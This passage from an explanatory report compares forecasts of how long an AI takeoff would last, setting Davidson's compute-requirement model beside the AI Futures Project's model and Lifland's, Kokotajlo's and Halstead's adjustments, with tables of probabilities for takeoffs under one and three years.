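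AI's own contribution to research is the main reason to expect the faster rates. Davidson's cautious guess was that when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it could also do 20% of AI research and would make that research about 1.3 times as fast. If it could do 40% of AI research by then, the research would be about 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automation shortened the whole takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, but in his best-guess case the takeoff shortened only from eight years to about five. Applying those two reductions to the example's mean of 3.1 years gives roughly 1.2 to 1.9 years. Neither reduction applies exactly, because growth before AI's contribution was much slower in his model.

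AI speeds up AI research mostly near the end of takeoff. In the 2025 revision of Davidson's model, people still do most of the useful research in the first years of takeoff, and the overall pace barely changes. Progress becomes 5 to 10 times as fast only when AI can do more than 80% of AI research. AI could then quickly learn to do the many difficult tasks that remain, provided they lie outside AI research. But if judging which experiments are worth running is among the last tasks AI learns to do, the acceleration comes too late to bring full automation much closer.

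If spending grew more slowly, crossing the gap would take longer. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that a 4 OOM gap would take 11 to 15 years under Cotra's 2020 projections, in which effective compute grows by 0.36 OOM a year at first and 0.26 later. A slowdown matters most for wide gaps, because developers might cross 1 OOM in a few months by moving chips from other uses into one very large training run, but they couldn't cross 7 OOM that way.

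A low training requirement brings a different delay, because takeoff doesn't end until there are enough chips to run the model in place of every worker. If 10^30 FLOP is enough for training, developers might have a capable model well before then. The 0.9 years in the first row is therefore a little too short at the working rate.

### Davidson's odds at two requirements

Davidson published two sets of odds for takeoff length, one using his own median compute requirement of 10^36 and the other using a median of about 10^31. Both sets assume that full automation arrives by 2100.

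| Takeoff length | Median requirement 10^36 | Median requirement 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Lowering the requirement by 5 OOM thus raises the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years by 20 percentage points. The illustrative update, which ends with a mean requirement of 10^32.4, gives a 25% chance of a takeoff under one year and a 66% chance of one under three years, at the working rate. These figures are close to Davidson's odds for the lower requirement, partly because the example uses his gaps. Some of his probability of a very short takeoff also comes from possible sudden jumps in capability. Assuming smooth progress and his usual requirement, he put the chance of a takeoff under one year at about 15%.

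One critic's experiments with Davidson's interactive model show how much the forecast can vary even when AI reaches 20% automation at the same compute, 10^32 FLOP. If the requirement for full automation rises to 10^39 FLOP, takeoff lasts about 8.6 years. If one algorithmic trick is enough to get from 20% to 100%, so that the compute gap is practically zero, takeoff lasts a little over nine months, presumably because developers still have to obtain the chips to run copies of the AI. Removing the gap brings full automation forward by only a little over a year, because Davidson's rule for the early tasks makes them harder when the gap shrinks, which delays the surge of investment by three years. With a curve that doesn't change the early tasks, full automation comes 3.4 years sooner.

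Davidson also concluded that takeoff would last more than ten years only if full automation was very hard to achieve. He found it difficult to get such a long takeoff from the model with a requirement below 10^38. At the working rate, a ten-year takeoff needs a gap of 11 OOM, which does imply an enormous requirement. But the critic points out that takeoff could be slow for other reasons. If AI automates the easy tasks, but developers run short of good data for the rest and disappointed investors pull back, growth in effective compute would stall. Takeoff could then last more than a decade even with a modest requirement. Davidson's simulations don't model data, so they aren't evidence against this possibility.

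### The AI Futures forecasts

AI Futures Project forecasts a later stretch of progress, from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version of the model gave a 26% chance that AI would cover this stretch in under a year and a 43% chance that it would take under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own estimates, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design and production and with the wider economy. He also thought that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would shift to research that needs fewer large experiments.

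Each simulation produces both an arrival date and a takeoff, so the model also shows how the two are related. The fastest takeoffs come from a feedback loop in which AI gets better at choosing research directions, which is enough by itself to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. The loop is at least that strong in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Early arrival and fast takeoff go together partly because the same inputs make AI more useful to researchers before and after it automates coding. But part of the pattern comes from the forecasters' assumption that progress in coding and progress in research judgement are correlated.

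Kokotajlo isn't sure that the relationship holds. He reasons that if full automation comes late, the world will have far more computing power by then, and the first methods to succeed will probably be wasteful, which leaves a lot of room for quick improvement. A late takeoff could therefore be extremely fast. In Davidson's terms, this would mean a high requirement with a high growth rate. The illustrative update leaves out this combination because it uses the same 1.1 OOM a year in every row.

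In August 2026, AI Futures Project revised its model to include the time it takes to train an AI that uses a better algorithm. In the earlier version, AI benefited from the algorithm at once. The change makes very fast takeoffs less likely and slows takeoff somewhat overall. But Lifland also now assumes that AI's research judgement improves faster, based on preliminary results from an evaluation, and this speeds takeoff up. He and Kokotajlo both still expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

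In that update, which included his first forecast, Brendan Halstead directly adjusted the shortest and longest takeoffs. He measured takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to full automation. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he gave each simulation an equal chance of a two-year, five-year or ten-year maximum, or no maximum. About half his simulations therefore have to finish within five years. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case research has sequential steps that the model leaves out. These limits are his judgements and reflect where he thinks the model is weakest.

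### Different start and end points

| Forecast | Start | End | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, requirement 10^36 | 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 100% of them | 25% | 50% |
| Davidson, requirement 10^31 | 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 100% of them | 40% | 70% |
| Davidson, AI research only | 20% of AI research | 100% of AI research | 10% | 30% |
| AI Futures Project's model, Lifland's inputs | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 26% | 43% |
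| Lifland's own odds | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% | 60% |

Lifland's odds look similar to Davidson's but cover a different interval. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, an Automated Coder is already doing at least half of AI research, compared with the 20% to 40% that Davidson expected at the start of his takeoff. Lifland's interval therefore probably starts later. It also ends later, at superintelligence, which goes well beyond Davidson's endpoint of AI that can do every task as well as a professional. Davidson's best guess was that getting from that endpoint to superintelligence would take less than a year, because so much AI labour would be available for research by then.

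The *Takeoff speeds report* considers other definitions of takeoff that don't need a list of tasks. One runs from when AI has doubled the world's output of cognitive work to when AI has multiplied it by ten. Another runs from 5% annual growth in world GDP to 20%. GDP growth is easier to observe, but shortages of machines and buildings could hold it down long after AI can do all cognitive work.

Actual use could lag in the same way. Davidson thought that if AI reliably does what people intend, its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Workers would resist being replaced, and governments would be slow to hand over important decisions. He expected much shorter delays within AI research, so AI companies could be near the end of their takeoff while most other employers were still starting theirs.
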